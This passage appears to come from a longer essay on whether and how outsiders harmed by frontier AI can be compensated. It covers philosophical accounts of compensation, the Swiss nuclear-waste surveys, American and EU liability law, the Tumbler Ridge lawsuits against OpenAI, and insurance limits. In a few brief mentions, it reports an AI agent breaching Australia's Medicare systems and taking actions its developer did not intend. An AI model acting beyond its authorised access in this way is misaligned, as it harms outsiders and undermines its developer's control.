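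The clearest evidence of large gains concerns users. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what those users paid. The estimate relies on survey answers, but even a third of that sum would be a lot of money. It does not include any gains to outsiders.

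Higher wages might spread the benefits of AI to more people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers with chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the study ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. These findings are evidence against claims that AI has already enriched everyone or cost masses of people their jobs.

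American data look worse for young workers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 285,000 firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the decline came from slower hiring. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, so AI may not explain all of the decline. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, and today's systems can do much more, so the effects on pay may now be larger, whether positive or negative.

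The security incidents show outsiders' losses more directly. Services Australia paid for repairs after the Medicare breach and gained nothing from the agent responsible. It may well have gained from other AI systems, perhaps by more than the repairs cost. Nobody seems to track these gains and losses for any outsider, so it is difficult for a developer to show that a particular person has benefited overall.

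An outsider who gains overall from AI may still have been treated inequitably. Suppose a model brings her $2 and its developer $98, while a version with better safeguards would have brought her $10 and the developer $80. She is $2 better off than she would be without AI, but $8 worse off than she would be with the safer version. Hansson's condition doesn't by itself specify which alternative to compare against, but a system that always let the developer choose would hardly be equitable.

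### Benefits that nobody asked for

Nozick imagines a man who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. However good the books are, the residents owe him nothing, because nobody can create a debt just by handing out benefits. A developer that points to the general benefits of AI makes a slightly different demand, because it wants outsiders to treat those benefits as settling a debt that it owes them.

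Suppose the man breaks the resident's window while throwing the books and owes her $200 for it. He can't fairly deduct the price of the books, because she might never have bought them, and even if she enjoys them, she would probably prefer an intact window. But suppose the book that broke the window also knocked down a wasps' nest that she was about to pay someone $200 to remove. Then it does seem fair to deduct that saving from what he owes.

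American courts can reduce damages when a wrongful act also benefited the victim. Under the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the benefit must have served the same interest that the act harmed, and it counts only as far as is fair. If thieves use a model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital's own staff use it to stop other break-ins, one could reasonably count that protection against the harm. Cheaper translation services would not make up for the theft of a patient's medical records, because they serve a different interest.

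The benefits of AI also come partly from people other than the developer. The Nairobi clinics had to build the assistant into their work, and their clinicians had to decide when to follow its advice. If a chemist discovers a drug with a model's help, much of the credit belongs to the chemist. Developers can say something similar about harms, since a thief who uses a model has chosen to steal. But a developer that denies responsibility for the theft for this reason can't also claim the whole value of the drug as its own contribution.

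### Proposals to pay in money

Several proposals would replace the general benefit with a payment. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits. A company would owe money once its profit passed a set fraction of the world's economic output, and the share would rise with the profit. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly. The promise would be a binding contract, but companies would be free not to make it.

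Suppose such a clause took 1 percent of profits above 0.1 percent of world output, which is roughly $110 billion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe

1% × ($200 billion − $110 billion) = $900 million,

or about 11 cents for each person on Earth. That would just cover the hospital patient's ten cents. Higher shares at higher profits would bring in far more, but a company that did great damage without making great profits would still pay nothing.

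OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and left the nonprofit with a stake of about 26 percent. The stake may be worth more than the right to returns above the cap, since it has value even without a windfall. The nonprofit announced $25 billion of spending on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers, but it chooses the recipients, and outsiders have no claim to a share.

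A public wealth fund, such as the one Sam Altman proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), would give people a share by law. Under his proposal, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, landowners would pay a similar tax, and every adult citizen of the United States would receive an annual distribution. In 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the ideas that governments might consider if AI disrupts the economy quickly, but did not endorse them. Both ideas would need legislation, and until it passes, neither Anthropic nor Altman's company, OpenAI, has to pay the public a dividend.

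Alaska shows that such a fund can work. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. But a right to a dividend can be weak. In 2017, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could pay out less than the statutory formula provided. The dividend also goes only to Alaskans. Altman's plan would likewise pay Americans every year, even those no model ever harmed, but would pay nothing to a patient in Sydney or Nairobi exposed to the same models.

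## Which harms can money not make good?

A compensation fund that never ran short would still fail some injured patients in Sydney and Nairobi. Money may not restore what a patient has lost, or she may die before it arrives. She may also object less to the loss than to how the developer treated her, for example by endangering her without asking.

### Losses with no equivalent

Suppose a thief uses a model to steal $5,000 from a violinist's bank account. If the bank puts the money back, she can do everything she had planned. Now suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's computers during her operation and she loses the use of a hand. A developer could pay for a larger house and a lifetime of travel, and she might eventually say that her life was as good as before, but she would no longer be a violinist.

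The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation in *Theories of compensation* (2010). Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the ends they already had, such as an artificial limb for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives them different satisfactions that leave them as well off overall, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. Nozick's definition of full compensation allows either, since it requires only that the person end up no worse off.

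Goodin thinks the difference matters when somebody imposes the loss. A painter may happily sell an irreplaceable picture, but that doesn't entitle the state to take it and leave a cheque. People's lives go better when their projects hang together over time, and they are entitled to choose those projects themselves. Turning the violinist into a traveller overrides both interests, however contented she becomes. So for Goodin, only means-replacing compensation can make an otherwise wrongful loss permissible. The developer should still pay the violinist, because money is better than nothing, but the payment doesn't justify the loss, although there may be some other justification for what the developer did.

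Goodin illustrates this with a survey for a planned third London airport, which asked residents what sum would make up for having to move away. Eight percent said no sum would. They meant that £5 million would not replace the friends they would leave behind, though they probably accepted that it would make them richer and, in some sense, better off.

On this view, ordinary property is easy to compensate for because its owner can use the money to replace it. Being able to buy a replacement matters more than being able to price the loss. A court could put a price on a patient's stolen medical records, but she couldn't use the award to make them private again. So means-replacing compensation can't make good some of the losses from frontier AI, even limited ones.

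Goodin's distinction between means-replacing and ends-displacing compensation is less sharp than his examples suggest. A fraud victim who gets her $5,000 back after a month may have missed her sister's wedding in the meantime. Economic change also constantly forces people to find new ends. A translator whose profession disappears may get a pension or retraining, but neither restores the work she chose. If ends-displacing payments cannot justify such changes, a government that allows the changes needs some other defence, and Goodin accepts that it may have one.

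### Victims who cannot collect

Money cannot compensate someone for their own death. The family can receive money for what they have lost, but a payment such as a widow's pension does not replace the person who died.

Goodin concludes that preventing an irreplaceable loss is better than compensating for it, and supports this with a calculation by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 percent to 5 percent. This implies that avoiding the loss of a breast is worth

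$5,000 / 0.05 = $100,000

to her. Suppose an insurer then offers her $20 of cover for each dollar of premium. For another $5,000 she could insure herself for the full $100,000, but she might sensibly insure only her medical bills, since no payout would restore the breast. People can therefore want far more spent on preventing a loss than they would want as insurance against it. A developer that set its safety budget by the payouts it expected to make would spend too little.

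Goodin makes the same point about soldiers. A government may pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but using that figure to decide whether flak jackets were worth the money would be very different.

Payment can still do some good when the victim gets nothing from it. Courts have awarded damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain damage was so severe that they couldn't know what they had lost. One argument for these awards is that killing or totally disabling someone should not cost the wrongdoer less than injuring them slightly. If an AI-assisted attack killed a patient, a claim by her heirs could likewise give a developer reason to be more careful.

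Extinction would leave no heirs to claim compensation, so the threat of a claim cannot deter anyone from risking it. A developer could pay people in advance, as Nozick suggested for risks of death, and they could enjoy the money while they lived. But the money would not replace many of the things they care about that extinction would take away, such as their children outliving them.

### "No worse off" and "would not mind"

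In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm rejects two arguments that full payment would make a harmful act permissible when the victim is alive and money can replace everything she has lost. Hayenhjelm finds both arguments behind Nozick's definition.

On the "no worse off" reading, a payment is enough if it restores the victim's well-being to what it would have been without the wrong. But a person can be wronged without losing any well-being, as the sleeper was when her housemate's revolver failed to fire, and this reading would then require no payment. It is also dangerous for the poor. A company could seriously violate the rights of someone who lacks food and schooling, then feed and educate her, and leave her better off overall. Few people would accept that building a clinic in a poor district entitles a company to do whatever it likes there.

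The "would not mind" reading relies instead on the preferences of the person harmed. If she is indifferent between being left alone and being harmed and then paid, she would presumably agree if asked. People reason this way when they borrow a partner's umbrella in the rain. They can do so because they know the partner has happily lent things before, whereas a developer knows almost nothing about most outsiders.

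Hayenhjelm argues that better knowledge would not solve the problem. Suppose a voter has read only one of two candidates' programmes and for now prefers that candidate. Nobody else may cast her vote for him on that basis, because she has the right to decide when she knows enough to choose. Indifference is also unusually hard to infer, because a person cannot live both with and without the harm, and whoever imposes it would have to know beforehand how she would compare the two.

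### What happened when Swiss residents were offered money

A Swiss survey shows how badly such inferences can go wrong. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. They then asked again on the assumption that everyone in the host community would receive compensation, with offers as high as $8,700 per person.

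Economists had generally expected money to help. When Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow replied on the assumption that the effect of a payment adds to that of altruism. The Swiss answers contradicted this expectation, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a summary of the research.

| Survey | Would accept without payment | Would accept with payment |
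|---|---|---|
| 305 residents | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 residents | 41.0% | 27.4% |

In the larger group, the number willing to accept the repository fell from about 155 people to 75 when the offer included several thousand dollars. At least 80 people therefore accepted it for nothing but refused it with the money, contrary to what an analyst using the "would not mind" reading would have assumed.

*The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) attributes the fall to people rejecting bribes and to the crowding-out of public spirit, in which payment replaces a sense of duty instead of adding to it. Residents might also have taken a generous offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. If so, larger offers should have put off more people, but the amount made no difference. Any offer at all may still have been enough to alarm them.

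Or perhaps they disliked the procedure. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) examined how acceptable people find markets and lotteries for choosing a nuclear waste site. It found that the public does not always accept either, and accepts lotteries only for choosing among sites that are already efficient. Someone might therefore accept a repository that her country needs but object to her village selling a site for it.

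More recent evidence is more favourable to compensation. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, a peer-reviewed article by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, reports a randomised choice experiment. The prospect of a repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power, which suggests that some wanted the electricity without the waste. Economic incentives reduced this free-riding. Unlike the Swiss surveys, the experiment measured support for nuclear power as well as for a site, so it doesn't show that the Swiss result was a mistake. But it does show that we shouldn't treat that result as a general law. Even Frey and colleagues thought that a "compensation cycle" might eventually win a host community's support.

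The surveys apply only partly to people whom nobody asked. The Swiss residents were considering a public project, at a known place, for waste that their country had to put somewhere. Many of them apparently felt some duty to help. A farmer in Kenya probably feels no comparable duty to OpenAI, so a payment would displace less public spirit. She might even welcome the money, since she faces the risk either way. The closest match to the Swiss case in AI is probably a town deciding whether to accept a data centre.

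The surveys are evidence against offering people money in advance to accept a risk, but they have little bearing on whether victims are owed compensation afterwards. Residents who turned down money for a repository might still have expected compensation if it had leaked.

### A price for pursuing one's own ends

If a man steals a bicycle and later replaces it with a new one, the owner has lost nothing, but she has still suffered a theft. For Hayenhjelm, a payment that covers only the loss treats theft no differently from an accident. A bully could also violate the same person's rights every week, as long as he paid in full each time. His victim might come to think less of herself and ask for less compensation, which would make further violations cheaper.

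Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, raises this objection within a larger argument about pollution and theories of natural rights. According to *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Railton stressed that such theories run into the problem of paralysis, which Nozick avoids by allowing people to impose some risks if they pay. Railton objects, in a passage Hayenhjelm quotes, that compensation is then "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". The victim's right entitles her only to be paid after somebody else has decided.

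The best reply is that when a ban would be hard to justify, as with the flights over Jeb's field in Endörfer's example, the victims would often get nothing without compensation. If everyone who benefits shares the cost, as Cai proposes, the payment looks more like a fair division of burdens than a fee that one party pays to do as it likes.

Paying can also be a way of respecting a right. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a backpacker breaks into a stranger's cabin and ransacks it to save his own life. Chapman's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on compensatory justice describes the break-in as justified, but as upsetting a moral balance that only compensation can restore. By paying, the backpacker acknowledges the owner's right to the cabin.

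This reply works better for the backpacker than for most developers. He would have died outside, and the owner wasn't there to ask. A developer usually has time to consult people and to make its model safer. If it pays for one attack and then releases the next model with the same weakness, it behaves more like the bully. Hayenhjelm likewise thinks the justification for a risk depends on whether people could pursue the same good with less risk. Even where they couldn't, payment doesn't change the developer's power to decide, so the reply answers only part of Railton's objection.

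### Compensation as an apology

Hayenhjelm thinks payment can sometimes repair a wrong, because a wrongful act sends the message that the victim matters less than she really does, and the wrongdoer can take that message back by paying.

Hayenhjelm calls compensation apologetic when the person offering it admits that the act happened and was wrong, accepts responsibility, shows remorse and means not to do it again. In one of her examples, a child breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner a whole collection of seashells, which hardly pays for the damage but plainly expresses regret. Her other example is the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society that had a reputation for wrecking restaurants and paying generously for the damage. Since its members kept doing it, nobody could take the money for remorse.

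Hayenhjelm's test for repair is whether a person who knew the facts would think the payment worthy of forgiveness. It doesn't depend on whether the victim actually forgives, because some people forgive far too easily and others never do. If OpenAI paid Services Australia's repair bill after the Medicare breach, for instance, the payment would cover the loss, but to pass the test OpenAI would also have to show that it regarded the intrusion as a wrong and was changing how it ran its agents.

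A large company may find it hard to show regret convincingly through compensation. One way is to give so much that it could never afford to repeat the offence, but Hayenhjelm admits that this is impractical for governments and big enterprises. Insurance helps victims by making payment more certain, but it also makes the payment even less convincing as an apology, because an insured developer can pay without further sacrifice or much thought for the people it harmed.

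Timing is also a problem, and it matters more for deployment. Hayenhjelm argues that apologetic compensation can repair a wrong only after it has happened. A developer that promises compensation on the day of release cannot sincerely regret what it is about to do, or intend not to do it. So a promise of payment cannot justify imposing a risk that would otherwise violate people's rights. This conflicts with ex post contractualism, on which a guarantee of payment is part of what makes some risks permissible. An ex post contractualist could answer that the guarantee was never meant as an apology, because with it in place there is no wrong to apologise for. The two views differ on whether exposing people to risk without their consent is a wrong in itself.

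Hayenhjelm does allow that payments made in advance can persuade people to consent to a risk, or make the burdens more equal when everybody has already accepted it. If a whole country has agreed to nuclear power, it can compensate those who live beside the plant, and it should try not to expose the same people to the next hazard. No such agreement exists for frontier AI, and each new release exposes many of the same people again.

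Apologetic compensation could go to people who suffered no loss. Hayenhjelm separates the wrong of exposing people to a risk from the wrong of harming some of them, and thinks a wrongdoer can make amends for either. A company that carelessly endangered a hospital's patients could owe something even to those who escaped unharmed. But she also suggests, without arguing for it, that compensation can fully make up for a wrong only where society already recognises the right that was violated. Outsiders have no generally recognised right against the risks of a frontier model, so if she is correct, they would need one before compensation could fully make up for exposing them.

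### Risks that nobody could repair

If compensation cannot justify a risk, perhaps we can still limit risks according to whether the harm could be repaired. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018), Hayenhjelm looks for a principle strict enough to rule out large catastrophes but not so strict that it stops desirable progress. Decision-makers are uncertain about the outcome, their own knowledge and what morality requires, so she wants a rule that doesn't rely on precise forecasts.

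Her Reparability Principle has two forms. The first forbids imposing a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing, rather than one example of it. The second covers harms that people could repair but not compensate for, and forbids risking more of such harm than they could realistically repair.

Neither form would prohibit most limited losses. Banks can refund stolen money, and hospitals can restore their computers from backups. A patient whose records leak has lost her privacy for good, but medical privacy in general survives. Goodin would say that money cannot justify her loss, but Hayenhjelm's principle would not forbid the risk of it.

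The harm from a mass-casualty event depends heavily on how much people can repair at once. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to its neighbours, but if 500 hospitals lose theirs on the same night, there may be nowhere to send them, even though engineers could repair any one of the systems within days. The second form therefore applies most strongly to correlated risks. Besides setting money aside, a developer could help hospitals keep spare systems, which would increase how much they could repair.

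Deaths fit the principle less neatly. Nobody can repair a death, but even a million deaths would not destroy humanity as a kind. Read literally, the principle's first form might not cover an epidemic because people survive it, and the second might not because the deaths were never reparable. That would be absurd, so the principle probably needs a separate clause for large numbers of deaths.

Extinction is the clearest case, because it would destroy humanity as a kind. A permanent loss of human control over the future would arguably destroy self-government. The first form prohibits imposing either risk but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. This avoids the dispute among experts, whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, only if any chance at all is enough. The principle would then forbid a release with one chance in eight billion of killing everyone, and the problem of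 paralysis would return. If only a serious chance counts, someone has to set the threshold. A limit of one in a thousand would rule out the companies' plans on Häggström's estimate of the danger and allow them on the estimate associated with LeCun.

If Aaronson is right that AI could protect humanity from other threats, refusing to build it could also lead to an irreparable loss. Under Hayenhjelm's principle, that loss would not count against refusing, because the principle covers only the risks that people impose.

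## Who pays now when AI harms an outsider, and could they pay for a catastrophe?

Even when money could repair a loss, an injured outsider receives compensation only if the law makes someone pay and that party can afford to. The violinist who lost the use of a hand when attackers shut down her hospital's computers could sue the attackers if anyone found them, and the hospital if its security was poor. If the attackers used a frontier model, she could also sue the developer, which is easier to find than the attackers and probably richer than the hospital.

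### What she must prove in an American court

California law generally requires people to pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, according to *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI liability. To win a negligence claim, the violinist would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law awards damages.

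The developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost because the tug didn't have one. The paper concludes that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry some legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

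Causation is harder to prove. Suppose that 2 percent of hospitals suffered an attack this serious each year before the model's release, and 3 percent did afterwards. If nothing else changed, the model's share of the attacks is

(3 − 2) / 3 = 33 percent.

A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The violinist and every other victim would lose on these figures alone, although the model caused a third of the injuries. If the rate had risen to 5 percent, the model would have caused 60 percent of the injuries and every victim could win, including the 40 percent whom criminals would have attacked anyway.

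Better evidence, such as the developer's records of how people used the model, could settle individual cases. But a victim has to suspect that a model was involved before she can ask a court to make the developer hand over those records.

One outsider, the American radio host Mark Walters, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. He also couldn't show any damage, because the journalist hadn't believed the story or published it.

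The violinist could instead claim that the model was a defective product, a claim that doesn't always require proof of carelessness. California's supreme court allowed bystanders to bring such claims in 1969, after a car with a faulty drive shaft crossed the road and hit another. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a different one. Outsiders to frontier AI likewise have no chance to inspect the model or choose a different one.

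It is less clear that a model counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenage user's suicide, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas the chatbot expressed. The violinist would also have to identify a defect, and many courts would expect her to show that a safer design was feasible. That could be hard, because a model that finds a weakness in a hospital's network for a thief may be doing exactly what it does for the hospital's security staff.

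Finally, the developer would blame the criminals. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, especially one that nobody could have foreseen. That argument is weaker if the company has publicly warned that criminals look for ways around its safeguards. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

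### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A mass shooting in Canada is now testing several of these rules. Police say that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. She had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned her account eight months before the shooting.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April in a federal court in San Francisco. They call the attack an "entirely foreseeable result" of the company's design choices (CBS News, *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*). Teachers, students and a principal sued in September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the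 number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia then brought its own suit (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The plaintiffs are suing over what another person did with the product, so their position is close to the violinist's.

According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), the victims' families claim that OpenAI was negligent because it did not tell the police about the account. They also claim that ChatGPT itself was dangerously defective, because it neither challenged the young woman nor guided her towards help in the real world.

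The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that its leaders overruled them to protect the company's reputation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had considered a referral but judged that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, though an apology is not an admission of legal liability. By 18 September, the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

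American law doesn't generally require people to warn others about a stranger's plans, but it makes exceptions. In 1976, California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company has a much looser relationship with its users than a therapist has with a patient, though in this case the company's staff had reviewed the user's conversations.

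The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Police had previously held the young woman under a mental health law, and according to the complaints, the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. OpenAI could argue that the police already knew she might be dangerous and still could not prevent the attack. The families could reply that officers who knew her would have taken a new report seriously.

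If the families won their failure-to-warn claim, the ruling might not help the violinist much, because her developer may never have noticed the attackers. A win could even give developers a reason to monitor users less closely, unless courts also treated poor monitoring as negligent.

### Losses with no remedy

Tort law covers the kind of injury the violinist suffered. But the hospital may have lost only money, such as fees from cancelled operations. American courts generally don't award negligence damages for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

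California's supreme court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of households from their homes. Nearby businesses lost many customers but could not recover the lost income because the gas had not damaged their property. The court worried that it would have no clear way to limit who could sue, since the businesses' suppliers had lost income too. If criminals used a model to shut down a payment network, thousands of shopkeepers could be in the same position.

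### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), would help the violinist more. It entitles any natural person harmed by a defective product to compensation, whether or not she bought or used it, and she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones.

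The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles some questions that remain open in America. Under it, software is a product even when people use it over the internet, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect, so a developer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in its terms of use. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

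The violinist would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the developer must then rebut it. If the product is defective, a criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

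This last rule covers less than it seems to. The preamble's example is a third party who exploits a security weakness in a product. A thief who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards arguably does that. But if the model helps him because his request looks innocent, it may not be defective, and then the violinist would have no claim under the directive.

The directive leaves out many outsiders, because companies and public bodies cannot claim for their own losses. People can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. The hospital therefore couldn't claim, though the violinist could. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, so a patient whose medical records leaked would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

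A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there, so the directive would probably not cover an internal agent that broke into a European health service from a test in California. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers could rely heavily on this defence because researchers understand so little about how models work, although it is hard to reconcile with the rule about unexpected behaviour. Countries may restrict the defence, and Finland excludes it.

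National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while five other countries, including Spain, had made no known progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A second European law would have helped with some of the claims this one leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, covered fault-based claims under national law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because member states were unlikely to agree. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)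 notes that the American vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI rules in Paris, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. A European hospital that wants to sue an AI developer for negligence therefore has to prove its case under ordinary national rules.

### California considers a shield

Some proposals would instead make it harder to sue developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests letting developers submit voluntarily to private bodies that check whether they meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that pass would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The proposal aims to reward careful companies with more certainty and to address the gravest harms first. But the violinist would lose her claim against a certified developer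 in exchange for a standard of care she had no part in setting.

California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, and Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Under the March 2025 version, certified developers had a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage unless they had acted with intent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that immunity makes people less careful and forces the injured to absorb losses they are not responsible for. The state's chamber of commerce and its association of consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

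Legislators weakened the shield and then removed it. A later version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have protected developers much less, since a victim suing for negligence has to prove a lack of care anyway. The final law, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary system for recognising expert auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show the court a good audit and still lose.

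Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI's explanation of the Medicare breach, that its models took actions it "did not intend", would therefore not be a defence in itself. A victim would still have to prove negligence and causation.

### The same expected loss, a million times the bill

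Even without these legal obstacles, victims would still depend on the developer's ability to pay. In the flight path example, the accidents were independent, so about ten of the ten million people exposed would each suffer a $2 million loss.

Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that all ten million suffer the loss at once, perhaps because an attack disables systems that they all depend on. The expected number of victims is still ten and the expected loss is still $20 million. But if the attack happens, the bill is

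10,000,000 × $2,000,000 = $20 trillion.

That is about 18 percent of what the whole world produces in a year.

Suppose the developer sets aside $50 million, enough to pay 25 victims in full. If accidents are independent, the fund would fall short in about 1 case in 56,000. With the correlated risk, it would fall short less often, in one case in a million, but each victim would then get only $5.

No AI developer could pay a bill of this size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $4 trillion in early 2026, a fifth of the total. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued it at about $500 billion, a fortieth of the total. Neither company could raise anything close to its market value after harming ten million people, because its shares would collapse. Shareholders would not have to cover the rest from their other property, since they can normally lose only what they invested.

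A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that this also weakens the incentive to take care. If a developer is worth $2 trillion, the most it can lose is $2 trillion, and the expected cost of the catastrophe to the company is

$2 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $2 million.

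Society's expected loss is ten times the developer's. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million would be well worth the price to society, but a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

Unlimited legal liability does not ensure that a company can pay for a catastrophe. The EU directive forbids countries to cap what a manufacturer owes, and Japan likewise set no limit on nuclear operators' liability. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not meet its obligations alone, so the Japanese government provided funds and took control of the company. The EU directive allows but does not require countries to create compensation funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money.

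### What insurers will cover

Insurers cannot easily spread a loss when all the claims arrive together, and a $20 trillion loss would far exceed what they normally pay. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Verisk that insured catastrophe losses worldwide will average $171 billion a year. At that rate, insurers would take about 117 years to pay $20 trillion.

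Developers are insured for much less than a catastrophe would cost. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would not have covered the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay that year to authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites, and claims from a catastrophe would be far larger.

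In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses, through a company called Armilla, against lawsuits by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI tool. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. A broker at Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

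### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that if a developer cannot pay after a catastrophe, the law might be able to make it pay earlier, when something smaller goes wrong (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Weil first argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks building and releasing frontier models could qualify. The violinist would then not have to show what the developer did wrong. The developer would also have a reason to release fewer dangerous models, as well as to take more care with each one.

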